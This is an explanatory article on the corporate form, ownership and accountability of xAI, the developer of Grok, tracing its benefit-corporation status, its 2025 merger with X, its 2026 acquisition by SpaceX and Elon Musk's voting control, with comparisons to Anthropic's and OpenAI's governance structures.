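# Who controls xAI: corporate form, ownership and accountability since the merger with X Corp

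## What company took over X Corp, and what has become of it?

xAI is the American artificial intelligence developer behind Grok, a family of large language models that most people know as a chatbot. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023. Two years later it combined with X, the social network that Musk had bought in 2022, when it was still Twitter. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired the pair in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June, so Grok now belongs to a company on the stock exchange. SpaceX renamed the AI business SpaceXAI in mid-2026, and since October its customer contracts have used yet another name, SpaceXSI.

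X was taken over by xAI Holdings (in full, X.AI Holdings Corp.), a private company that owned it for ten months and no longer exists. Much of the writing on xAI still describes that company. Each deal changed who owned the AI business, whose votes counted and what outsiders could find out, so a statement about xAI that was true in 2025 may well be false now.

### X.AI Corp., and how a corporation works

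The first company in the succession was X.AI Corp. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from Nevada's online business register, dates its formation to 9 March 2023. According to Quartz, Musk started it with a team of 11 researchers and announced it that July. In its *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer, xAI says it entered the market in November 2023. The company began as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public benefit, but had dropped that status by May 2024.

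A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners, so it can hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its founders create it by filing a charter with a US state. The charter, called articles of incorporation in Nevada and a certificate of formation in Texas, sets out the company's purpose, classes of shares and basic rules. The choice of state matters more than the office address. X.AI Corp. had its main office in Palo Alto, California, but Nevada law governed the dealings between its directors and shareholders.

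Shareholders own the corporation and elect its board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and makes the biggest decisions, including whether to merge with another company. A merger or a change to the charter normally also needs a shareholder vote. Shares carry votes, but a charter may give one class of share many times the votes of another, so someone with well under half of the shares can still win every vote.

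### March 2025: a new parent for xAI and X

On 28 March 2025 Musk announced that xAI had bought X, paying X's owners entirely in shares. Sullivan & Cromwell's *xAI and X Merge in a $113 Billion Transaction* (2025), a notice from the law firm that advised Musk and both companies, puts the value of xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. The figure for X is the $45 billion value of the whole business minus $12 billion of debt. At those values, X's owners received about 29% of the combined company.

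Both companies were private, so neither valuation came from a stock market. Founders, employees and invited investors trade shares in a private company by arrangement. In the summer of 2025, for instance, xAI found buyers for about $7 million of stock belonging to the engineer it later sued. A private company also has no general duty to publish its accounts, and *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that neither xAI nor X had to disclose its finances. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in a listed company, which in return must publish audited accounts every year, results every quarter and prompt notice of major events.

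X.AI Holdings Corp. took over X Corp. by acquiring its parent, X Holdings Corp. On the same day, it acquired X.AI Corp., the developer of Grok. Both acquired companies became its wholly owned subsidiaries, so X.AI Corp. never owned X Corp., although headlines said xAI was buying X. These legal steps only became public in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus, the disclosure document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public.

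This kind of parent is a holding company, a company whose main business is owning other companies. Whoever controls the holding company also controls its subsidiaries, because the parent casts all the votes in them. The outside investors in xAI and X exchanged a stake in one business for a stake in both.

### February 2026: the sale to SpaceX

SpaceX (legally Space Exploration Technologies Corp.) was incorporated in Delaware in March 2002 and converted to a Texas corporation on 14 February 2024. It signed an agreement to buy xAI Holdings on 31 January 2026 and completed the purchase on 2 February. Condon and O'Brien (2026) reported the next day, in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, that neither side had published the terms. The terms became public later because SpaceX had to attach the contract, *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (SpaceX, 2026), to its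 prospectus.

The purchase ran through two shell companies that SpaceX had set up in Nevada:

1. K2 Merger Sub Inc. merged into X.AI Holdings Corp. This made xAI Holdings a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX and turned its shareholders' stock into a right to SpaceX stock.
2. Immediately afterwards X.AI Holdings Corp. merged into K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC and ceased to exist. The surviving shell took the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

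The parties used two steps for tax reasons. They intended the steps together to count as a "reorganization", which generally lets shareholders swap stock without an immediate tax bill. The second step also changed the company above Grok from a corporation to a limited liability company (LLC), X.AI Holdings LLC. An LLC has members instead of shareholders, and this one's only member is SpaceX. Since 2 February 2026, nobody outside SpaceX has held a share or a vote in the AI business itself.

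Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, with fractional shares rounded up. A holder of 1,000 xAI shares therefore received 144 SpaceX shares, which became 720 after a five-for-one split that May. xAI's low-vote stock became SpaceX Class A stock, with one vote per share, and its high-vote stock became Class B, with ten. Current and former staff could instead take $75.46 in cash for each eligible share, but the agreement excluded Musk from this option by name. That price implies a value of about $527 per SpaceX share before the split.

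Quartz reports values of $250 billion for xAI and $1.25 trillion for SpaceX and xAI combined. The contract supports the xAI figure. About 3.19 billion xAI shares were outstanding, worth $241 billion at the cash price, and options, stock units and shares already promised to investors bring the total to roughly $250 billion. Ten months earlier, Musk had valued xAI and X together at $113 billion. Part of the increase came from new investment, since xAI Holdings had agreed to a further sale of shares in December 2025. The rest is harder to judge from outside because SpaceX was also private and Musk controlled both companies.

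### "Dissolved as a separate company"

On 6 May 2026 Musk wrote on X that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company" and would "just be SpaceXAI", as quoted in China Daily's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). USPTO's *SPACEXAI* (2026) dates the US trademark application for the new name to the same day.

SpaceX's Class A shares began trading on Nasdaq and its Texas sister exchange on 12 June under the symbol SPCX. SpaceX put the proceeds from the offering at about $85.7 billion in a press release of 15 June, *Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Investors who want a stake in Grok have to buy into the rockets and the Starlink satellite network as well. In July SpaceX retired the xAI brand and changed the logo and the account name on X, according to it-daily's *xAI Becomes SpaceXAI as Musk Completes the Rebrand*.

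Documents from the weeks after Musk's post suggest that xAI still exists as a company, though some press accounts take all this to mean that it does not. Legally dissolving a company requires a filing with the state and the settlement of its debts, not just a new logo. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers, dated 12 May, still names X.AI LLC, a Nevada company, as the contracting party. SpaceX's amended prospectus of 1 June defines "xAI", in the present tense, as X.AI Holdings LLC together with its subsidiaries. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), a whistleblower-retaliation suit of 9 June, names X.AI Corp. as a defendant alongside SpaceX. The lawsuit is the weakest evidence of the three, because a plaintiff can name a company that no longer exists.

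The successor of xAI Holdings is X.AI Holdings LLC, and the company most easily confused with it is X.AI LLC. In April 2026, X.AI LLC sued Colorado's attorney general over the state's AI law, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) shortens its name to "xAI" throughout. X.AI LLC is older than the successor and lower in the corporate structure. In August 2025, months before SpaceX became involved, xAI had described it to another court as a wholly owned subsidiary of X.AI Corp. The meaning of "xAI" also varies by document: in the merger agreement it is X.AI Holdings Corp., in the prospectus it is X.AI Holdings LLC and everything below it, and in court papers it is whichever company is suing.

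X Corp. also remains a separate company. A filing with the California Secretary of State lists it as a Nevada corporation. It and X.AI LLC were separate plaintiffs in a case against Apple and OpenAI, and OpenAI (2026) filed a brief in that case on the day SpaceX completed its purchase.

Just before the listing, the chain of ownership most probably ran from SpaceX to X.AI Holdings LLC, then to X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC, with X Corp. on a parallel branch under X Holdings Corp. The top link is certain because it is based on the merger agreement and the prospectus. The lower links are based on descriptions from 2025, and SpaceX could have rearranged them since without anyone else's approval.

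At least one name has changed again. SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 27 October, name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company with its main office in Austin, Texas, as the contracting party. SpaceXSI named the same company in its business terms that day. This is probably X.AI LLC under a new name, because both are Nevada LLCs in the same role, but it could be a new company that took over the contracts. The difference matters to anyone with a claim over Grok, who needs to know which company to sue, because a contract binds the company that signed it and a parent does not normally answer for its subsidiary's debts.

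### Why SpaceX's accounts now include X in 2023

SpaceX bought xAI Holdings in February 2026, but SpaceX's accounts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 include the results of both X and xAI. This is because of an accounting rule about common control, which applies when the same person controls both companies before and after a deal between them.

In an ordinary takeover, control passes from one owner to another at a price they bargained over. The buyer therefore records what it bought at current value and anything it paid above that as an asset called goodwill, and it counts the new business's revenue and losses only from the day of purchase. When one person controls both sides, control does not change hands, so accountants treat the deal as a reorganization of what that person already had. The assets keep their old book values, and the accounts combine the businesses for as much of the period covered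 as they were under common control.

SpaceX applied this treatment to both mergers, on the ground that Musk had held a majority of the votes in SpaceX, xAI and X throughout the three years. It recast its past accounts as though the three had been one company, with xAI included from March 2023, when it began operations. Recasting accounts in this way is different from correcting an error. The $250 billion price created no new goodwill, so it does not appear as an asset. The recast accounts also leave out payments that the three businesses made to one another while they were separate. SpaceX provided no separate financial statements for xAI or X, reasoning that the combined ones already covered them, so the prospectus discloses their finances from the private years only in combined form.

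While xAI was private, outsiders had to infer from press reports how firmly Musk controlled it. SpaceX has now stated in audited accounts that Musk had the majority of votes in all three companies, and the accounting treatment depends on that being true.

Regular reporting began after the listing. The first quarterly report, in early August, showed a surge in revenue, a smaller loss than Wall Street had expected and sharply higher spending on AI (Condon, 2026, *SpaceX races toward Musk's $1 trillion dream*). The table shows the position in each period since the merger with X.

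| Period | Parent of the AI business | Parent's state | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private xAI Holdings: 28 March 2025 to 2 February 2026 | X.AI Holdings Corp. | Nevada | None required |
| Subsidiary of private SpaceX: 2 February to 11 June 2026 | SpaceX, through X.AI Holdings LLC (Nevada) | Texas | No regular reports; prospectus before the share sale |
| Part of listed SpaceX: since 12 June 2026 | SpaceX | Texas | Yes: annual and quarterly reports, and notice of major events |

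## What did benefit corporation status require, and what ended with it?

xAI was a benefit corporation for about a year, and it gave up the status ten months before the merger with X. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, lists the changes from the company's Nevada filings. X.AI Corp. started out in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company. It amended its charter in April 2023 to become a benefit corporation, and amended it again in May 2024 to stop being one.

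xAI's benefit corporation status came from chapter 78B of the Nevada Revised Statutes. The history notes in the current text, Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026), show no amendment since lawmakers passed the chapter in 2013, so the same rules applied to xAI.

### What the company had to do

A Nevada corporation becomes a benefit corporation by saying so in its charter. In addition to its ordinary business, it then has the purpose of creating "general public benefit", which means a significant good effect on society and the environment overall, judged against a standard written by an outside body. The charter may also name a specific benefit, such as better health or the advancement of knowledge.

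xAI's filing, as Gizmodo quoted it, gave the company's purpose as having "a material positive impact on society and the environment", wording that comes straight from the statutory definition. Every Nevada benefit corporation has this purpose even if its filing doesn't state it, so the clause did not commit xAI to anything specific about AI. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 gave a different registered purpose, about scientific discovery and understanding the universe. That would have been a specific benefit if it was in the charter, but the Institute's later entry leaves it out.

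Directors of a benefit corporation must consider how their decisions affect shareholders, the workforce, customers, the community, and the local and global environment. They must also consider the company's own short-term and long-term interests and its ability to deliver the benefit. Officers have a similar duty where they have discretion. The duty is only to consider these interests. Directors need not rank any above another unless the company has declared that a specific benefit comes first. A board could discuss the air pollution from a planned power plant, decide that the company needed the electricity, and build the plant.

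The annual benefit report was the most concrete obligation. A benefit corporation must send one to every shareholder within 120 days of the end of its financial year, or together with any other annual report. It must also post the report on its website, but it may remove directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information, which could be a large amount for an AI developer. In the report, the company must explain how it pursued its public benefit, how far it succeeded and what got in the way. The board must also give its opinion on whether the company failed in any material respect and, if so, describe the failure.

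The report must also assess the company's social and environmental performance against a third-party standard. The body that writes the standard must have no material financial tie to the company, and industry representatives may fill no more than a third of its governing board. It must also publish its criteria and how it weights them. The company chooses the standard and applies it to itself, and nobody has to audit the result. An outsider only has to write the standard, so The Decoder overstated the rule when it reported that an outsider would have to assess xAI's compliance every year.

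### Who could sue, and who could end the status

Chapter 78B allows only one kind of lawsuit over a company's failure to pursue its public benefit, a "benefit enforcement proceeding". The company can bring one itself. The following can bring one on its behalf, as a derivative suit:

- a shareholder who owned at least 2% of any class or series of shares when the alleged failure happened
- a director
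- a person or group owning at least 5% of the company's parent
- anyone else whom the charter or bylaws authorize.

Under the statute, the state attorney general could sue xAI over the public benefit only if the company's charter or bylaws allowed it, and there is no sign that they did. The Future of Life Institute wrote in the July 2025 index that Nevada, unlike Delaware, lets its attorney general sue a benefit corporation that departs from its mission. The statute does not support this, and the Institute's 2026 entry on xAI no longer includes the claim. Members of the public cannot sue, because directors owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant to help.

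An investor who sued and won would at best recover the money they spent on the case. The company, its directors and its officers owe no damages for failing to create a public benefit. If the company broke the rules without justification, the court may award the plaintiff's reasonable expenses, including lawyers' fees. The chapter mentions no other remedy, though a judge could presumably order a company to publish a missing report.

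To adopt or end benefit corporation status, a company needs two-thirds of the votes in every class and series of its stock, including shares that normally carry no vote. A merger that would end the status needs the same approval. Shareholders who object to adopting the status can make the company buy their shares at market value, but the section on ending the status doesn't give them that right.

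SpaceX later stated in its accounts that Musk held a majority of the votes in xAI at the time, but a majority alone would not have been enough to make the change. If xAI followed the statute in May 2024, holders of two-thirds of every class agreed to the change, so its outside investors either supported it or held too little of any one class to block it.

### A change that went unnoticed for 15 months

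Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, found the filings. It uses litigation and public advocacy to reduce risks from AI and biotechnology. CNBC made the finding public in August 2025, and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarized the CNBC report. There is no sign that the March 2025 merger papers restored the status, and five months later MediaPost treated it as gone.

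Reports from the end of 2023 put the start of the status later than April. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure*, citing the news site The Information, refers to a filing in late November. The April date is more reliable because it comes from the sequence of charter amendments. The November document was probably a later revision of the charter. Any full revision would have had to repeat the benefit clause to keep the status, so a reporter who found only that document could easily mistake it for the filing that first adopted the status.

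xAI apparently never published a benefit report. MediaPost states that it failed to deliver them "in Nevada", although the statute requires a company to send reports to shareholders and post them online, not to file them with the state. The timing is tight as well. If xAI's financial year ended in December, its first report was due by 29 April 2024, days or weeks before the status ended. So xAI probably missed one report, not a series of them. A private copy may have gone to shareholders, but a public one should have been on the website.

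xAI does not appear to have explained why it dropped the status. MediaPost's account includes no reason from the company. One could guess that investors disliked it or that the paperwork was a nuisance, but the filings offer no support for either.

### What Musk's side told the court

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that its leaders had turned a charity he helped fund into a business to enrich themselves. X.AI Corp. was a co-plaintiff. In the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) of 14 November, Musk's lawyers Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen called the company "a Nevada benefit corporation", six months after it had stopped being one. A party swears that a verified complaint is true. The description helped their case, because they presented xAI as suing to keep AI development safe and responsible for society at large.

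They repeated it in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) of 22 May. That repetition is weaker evidence of an intent to mislead than it looks, because the lawyers, according to a footnote, had left most of the earlier text unchanged under a court order. This does not excuse the November version. CNBC's explanation, as quoted by MediaPost, was that Musk's own attorney seemed not to know about the change.

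Others also missed the charter amendment. OpenAI (2025) called xAI a Nevada public benefit corporation in its counterclaims that April, although it had a strong incentive to catch its opponent in a false statement. Fortune (2025) listed xAI among the benefit corporations in May, as did the AI Safety Index in July. The amendment was on a public register the whole time, but filing it there was a weak safeguard if nobody checked.

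At the trial in Oakland in 2026, Musk said that operating an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and agreed that xAI suffered from that risk. He was answering questions from William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, on 29 April, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports a stronger claim by Musk, that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit. Bloomberg's article is the better guide to his view of xAI because it quotes the exchange. Musk also told the jury that he had no objection to for-profit AI companies as such, only to turning a nonprofit into one.

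The next day Savitt asked Musk why he had never formed a nonprofit to pursue advanced AI if nonprofit ownership mattered so much. Musk answered that he had, by creating OpenAI, and asked, "Why would I create another one?", according to Piedmont Exedra. In closing arguments, another OpenAI lawyer argued that Musk had launched xAI as a for-profit, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. This was accurate even for xAI's year as a benefit corporation, because benefit corporations are for-profit companies.

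Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May. Fortune (2026) reported that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late, and that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the verdict had no bearing on xAI's corporate form. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

### Did losing the status matter?

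The best argument that losing benefit corporation status made xAI less accountable is that it ended the requirement for an annual benefit report. While xAI was private, the board would have had to say publicly each year whether the company was doing any good. Directors and investors with at least 2% of a class of shares also lost the right to sue over the public benefit. But outsiders would probably not have learned much about Grok's safety from the report, because the statute calls for a standard covering overall social and environmental performance and does not require tests of AI models.

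xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is the example critics use. A month after dropping the status, xAI began powering it with dozens of natural gas turbines, MediaPost reports, and by August 2025 the promised pollution controls had not appeared. The civil rights organization NAACP sued, alleging violations of the Clean Air Act. A benefit corporation's board would have had to consider the neighbors and the local air. It could still have approved the turbines, though, and the Clean Air Act applies to companies of every kind. A month is also a short time in which to arrange dozens of turbines, so xAI may well have planned them while it was still a benefit corporation.

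An ordinary company's directors can also take such interests into account. According to Lawfare, legal doctrines give safety-minded managers considerable leeway to weigh social risks, although norms and practices push them towards profit. Chapter 78B states that Nevada directors already have this freedom. Benefit corporation status required them to consider these interests, but a plaintiff would struggle to prove that a board had not done so.

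There is almost no record of anyone enforcing a benefit corporation's duties in court. In May 2025 Obsolete, a Substack publication by a freelance journalist, reported that legal scholars could not find any case enforcing the mission of a Delaware public benefit corporation. That evidence comes from another state. Suing is probably not worth the trouble, since few people are entitled to sue and they cannot win damages, though the lack of lawsuits could also mean that companies behave well. xAI seems to have missed the one report it owed, and there is no sign that anyone took it to court.

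The later mergers would have weakened enforcement anyway. From March 2025 xAI Holdings owned all of X.AI Corp., so no outside investor could have held 2% of it. Outsiders would have needed 5% of the parent, alone or as a group, which was worth about $5.7 billion at the merger valuation. After SpaceX bought the business, a 5% stake would have been worth more than $60 billion at the reported combined value of $1.25 trillion, assuming the rule reaches a parent several levels up. Only Nevada corporations qualify for Nevada's benefit corporation status, so neither SpaceX, a Texas corporation, nor X.AI Holdings, an LLC, could adopt it today.

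So benefit corporation status constrained xAI very little. LASST concluded more broadly from the episode that organizing as a benefit corporation "is not a robust way to ensure safe AI systems". The xAI case supports that conclusion for a company that relies on the status alone.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI differ

Anthropic (the developer of Claude) and OpenAI are also benefit corporations, under Delaware's version of the law. Each has a separate body that can appoint directors. xAI had no such body. Its shareholders elected the board, and Musk had most of the votes.

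At Anthropic this body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members, according to Anthropic (2026), hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which draws on the charter, reports that in early October 2026 the trust elected four of the seven directors and shareholders elected the other three, with one of the trust's seats vacant. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) adds that the trust can stop company decisions, a stronger power than the right to advance notice that the Future of Life Institute describes.

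Anthropic was still called "Anthropic, PBC" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its November stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the structure in that filing, one special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust still elects most of the board. This should make the benefit status harder to drop than it was at xAI, because in Delaware a charter amendment normally starts with the board, and the founders' votes do not choose most of its members.

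The trust has its own weak points. Its members choose their successors, and its governing agreement is not public. loops found nothing in the charter that lets shareholders override the trust, but presumes the private agreement lets a large majority of them dissolve it. The Future of Life Institute likewise describes "failsafe" provisions that let large majorities of shareholders change the arrangement. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on the structure. It is too early to tell how it will hold up.

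OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and held a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, according to *OpenAI converts to public benefit corporation, clearing way for future IPO* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* described the same two-part structure in May 2026. According to Obsolete, OpenAI's lawyers had told California's attorney general that the nonprofit's board would be able to fire the business's directors. A Foundation committee also oversees safety and security across the group.

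Critics of the OpenAI plan thought it gave up too much. The previous structure put the company's duty to its mission ahead of profit, but directors of the new corporation must balance the two. Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain, a coalition that LASST helped to organize, told Obsolete that the change moved enforcement from attorneys general to "self interested shareholders". Attorneys general had a say in the restructuring because OpenAI began as a charity and they have authority to protect charitable purposes. xAI was never a charity, so it could drop its public purpose without asking any public official.

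## Who can overrule Elon Musk?

No group of SpaceX shareholders can outvote Musk. *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’* (Occhino, 2026) put his holding in October 2026 at about 45% of the shares and roughly 82% of the votes. He can choose every director, and no one can remove him from his posts without his consent. Only the courts, or directors willing to refuse him, could overrule him, and SpaceX's bylaws make it hard for a shareholder to go to court.

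### Control of xAI Holdings

Musk held a majority of the votes at xAI Holdings, but not necessarily a majority of the equity, because the company had high-vote stock. Nevada requires a corporation to file an annual list of its directors and officers, but not of its shareholders, so xAI Holdings never had to publish the size of his stake.

According to the 3 June version of SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk was chief executive and a director of xAI from March 2023, and chief technology officer and a director of X from October 2022. After the two merged in March 2025, he was president, treasurer, chief executive and a director of the combined company until SpaceX bought it.

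### Counting the votes at SpaceX

SpaceX has published its share counts, so anyone can check the sum. The underwriters of the June offering took all the extra shares they had an option to buy, as SpaceX announced when the sale closed. On that basis:

- Musk has 849 million Class A shares with one vote each and 5,219 million Class B shares with ten, which makes 53.0 billion votes.
- All shareholders together, including Musk, have 7,464 million Class A and 5,696 million Class B shares, which makes 64.4 billion votes.

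Musk had 82.3% of the votes and 46.1% of the equity after the offering. If each share had carried one vote, he would have been just short of a majority.

Other figures circulate, mainly because people count different things. SpaceX published the table's three voting percentages for May and June. The equity percentages beside them, and everything in the first row, are calculated from SpaceX's share counts.

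| Date | What the figure counts | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | Before the offering, without restricted shares | 42% | 79% |
| 1 May 2026 | Before the offering, with his options | 50% | 85.1% |
| June 2026 | After the offering, with his options | 48% | 84.4% |
| June 2026 | After the offering, without his options | 46% | 82.3% |
| October 2026 | Occhino's figures | about 45% | about 82% |

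The options cover 350 million Class B shares. SEC rules count shares that a person can acquire through options within 60 days as already owned, so the ownership table shows 85.1% and the cover shows a lower number. Fortune (2026) gave 82.4% on 3 June, before anyone knew whether the underwriters would take the extra shares. The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026) rounded it to 82%. New shares issued to staff or for acquisitions would explain the slightly lower equity figure in October.

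The 79% figure either is old or leaves out 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which Musk has not yet earned. To earn 1 billion of them, he has to raise SpaceX's market value to a series of targets and establish a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market value and on data centers beyond Earth. But he can already vote all 1.3 billion shares, which carry about a fifth of the company's votes.

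### How much could he sell?

Suppose one person holds all the ten-vote shares and no others, and these shares make up a fraction *e* of the equity. That person has 10*e* votes for every 1 − *e* held by everyone else. A majority requires 10*e* > 1 − *e*, so *e* must be more than 1/11, or about 9.1%.

The real threshold is higher because other people hold 477 million Class B shares. Class B shares normally turn into Class A when their owner sells them, so each one Musk sold would also give the buyer one vote. If he sold all his Class A stock first, and nobody else converted or sold Class B shares, he would need about 1.59 billion Class B shares to keep a majority of the votes. That is 12% of the equity, roughly a quarter of what he has now.

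He could keep control of the board with even less. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, as long as any Class B share exists. Musk needs just over 477 million Class B shares, or 3.6% of the equity, to outvote all other Class B holders combined. His restricted shares alone are well above that number, so he could sell every share he owns outright and still choose most of the board, as long as he stayed employed at SpaceX.

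None of this can happen soon, because Musk agreed with the underwriters not to sell for 366 days after the offering. His position could strengthen in the meantime, because SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to him, his family and certain related entities, and other holders' Class B shares lose their extra votes when sold.

### The board

SpaceX went public with eight directors. Since 51% of eight is 4.08, Class B holders elect five of them. All shareholders elect the other three together, which for now means that Musk elects those too. SpaceX named the following people in June:

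| Director | Elected by | Independent, according to the board | Main ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Class B | No | Founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman |
| Gwynne Shotwell | Class B | No | SpaceX's president since 2008 |
| Antonio Gracias | Class B | No | Tesla director 2007–2021; on the boards of Musk's companies Neuralink and The Boring Company; runs Valor, which leases equipment to xAI |
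| Donald Harrison | Class B | Yes | Executive at Google, which has invested in SpaceX |
| Luke Nosek | Class B | Yes | Co-founder of PayPal, as is Musk; SpaceX director since 2008 |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | All shareholders | Yes | Current Tesla director |
| Randy Glein | All shareholders | Yes | Co-founder of DFJ Growth, a SpaceX investor; observer on the board from 2009 |
| Steve Jurvetson | All shareholders | Yes | Tesla director 2009–2020 |

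"Independent" here follows the stock exchange's definition, which mostly concerns a director's dealings with SpaceX itself and does not rule out a long association with Musk. Three of the seven other directors sit or have sat on Tesla's board.

Only holders of a majority of the Class B shares can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he holds 91.6% of those shares. Class B holders must also approve certain mergers and sales, and any change to the rights of their class. They can act by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice, so Musk could dismiss any of the other four Class B directors with his signature alone and without giving a reason.

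As a controlled company, SpaceX need not have a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for pay and nominations. Occhino writes that it uses both exemptions. However, the board counted five of its eight initial directors as independent, so only the committee exemption was clearly necessary. Gracias sits on the pay and nominations committee. The audit committee must still consist entirely of independent directors.

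Shareholders who want to put a proposal to a vote must also have held a minimum stake for six months and must solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so no proposal can meet the 67% requirement unless its sponsor solicits Musk. SpaceX gives the minimum stake as 3% of the voting shares in its risk factors, but as either $1 million of stock or 3% in its summary of the Texas statute. These thresholds are very different, and a shareholder would have to check the bylaws to see which applies.

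### Taking Musk to court

Texas law protects directors in much the same way as the Nevada law that applied to xAI Holdings. Section 78.138 of the Nevada Revised Statutes presumes that directors act in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interests. A shareholder who wants damages must overcome that presumption and prove a breach of duty involving intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Texas adds acts beyond the company's legal powers to that list. Even a reckless decision is probably not enough in either state.

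Nevada and Texas differ most in who can sue. Nevada sets no minimum stake for an ordinary derivative suit on the company's behalf. Since 2025, Texas has let a listed company set a minimum of up to 3% of its shares, and SpaceX chose 3%. SpaceX valued that stake at about $53 billion at the offering price, and it was worth about $64 billion at the first day's closing price.

Several shareholders can pool their holdings to reach the 3% threshold. Apart from Musk, the only person above that level in SpaceX's table of insiders and large holders is Gracias, whose Valor funds hold about 3.8%. He is therefore the shareholder best placed to sue the board, but he is also a director. A federal district court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company, though later courts could disagree.

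SpaceX's bylaws also determine where a shareholder can bring a case. Disputes with the company, its directors or Musk as controlling shareholder go first to the Texas Business Court. The mandatory arbitration often mentioned in accounts of the offering is the fallback. A case goes to private arbitration in Houston only if another court refuses, in a final judgment, to transfer it to the Business Court. If a court finds the arbitration clause unenforceable, the case goes to a federal court in Houston.

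Shareholders give up the right to a jury trial and cannot bring a class action, whichever forum hears the case. Someone who lost $5,000 because of a false statement would have to sue alone, and the suit would cost more than they could recover. SpaceX applies these rules to federal securities claims too, even though federal law gives federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over many of them. The company admits that this position is untested.

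A SpaceX shareholder with a complaint like the one in *Pampena v. Musk* could not bring a class action or get a jury trial and, if the bylaws hold up, could not sue in federal court. In that case, investors who sold Twitter stock in 2022, while Musk was buying the company, brought a class action against him in a federal court in California. In March 2026 a jury found that two of his statements had violated securities law and rejected the other claims. The court entered a partial judgment against him personally in April, and he challenged it in May.

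### Deals between Musk's own companies

When one person controls both sides of a merger, the other shareholders depend on someone else to negotiate the price. In the March 2025 deal between xAI and X, a higher value for X meant more shares for its owners and a smaller stake in the combined company for xAI's investors. Musk was a director and officer of both companies, and Sullivan & Cromwell advised both, so neither group of investors could rely on that firm to take its side against the other.

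SpaceX's purchase of xAI had the same problem on a larger scale. Six of the eight directors in the table were already on SpaceX's board when it signed the agreement. One of them, Gracias, also had business with xAI, since an xAI subsidiary was leasing computing equipment from Valor. The subsidiary paid Valor $885 million in 2025 and another $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026. Three such leases total $20.2 billion over their full terms, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments.

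Gracias may have stayed out of the decision. The June prospectus's section on insider dealings mentions the purchase but not who negotiated it or voted on it, which is a serious gap for a $250 billion deal. SpaceX planned to adopt a policy with the listing under which its audit committee would review insider transactions above $120,000, and members with a personal interest could not vote.

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted on a proposal that the company invest in xAI. There were about 1.06 billion votes in favor, 916 million against and more than 473 million abstentions. Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed with about 43% support, although it had a majority when abstentions are excluded. The vote was only advisory, so the board was still free to invest. Tesla disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI two months after the vote, as Occhino recounts.

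Tesla's investment in xAI has done fairly well. By May 2026 Tesla owned 19 million SpaceX Class A shares, worth about $2.6 billion at the offering price. If all of them came from its xAI stock, the exchange ratio implies that Tesla paid about $75.46 per xAI share, the same price that SpaceX offered xAI staff in cash. This is a reasonable response to the complaint that Tesla overpaid, but it doesn't address the objection that the board went ahead after losing the vote.

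The next deal could be a much bigger one, a merger of Tesla and SpaceX that would create a company worth about $3.5 trillion. On 20 October 2026 Musk said the merger would be "a good idea" and that both companies had formed special committees at shareholders' request (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'*). He called himself a "conflicted party" who could not take part in the talks, and said it would be "overstating it" to treat a merger as certain.

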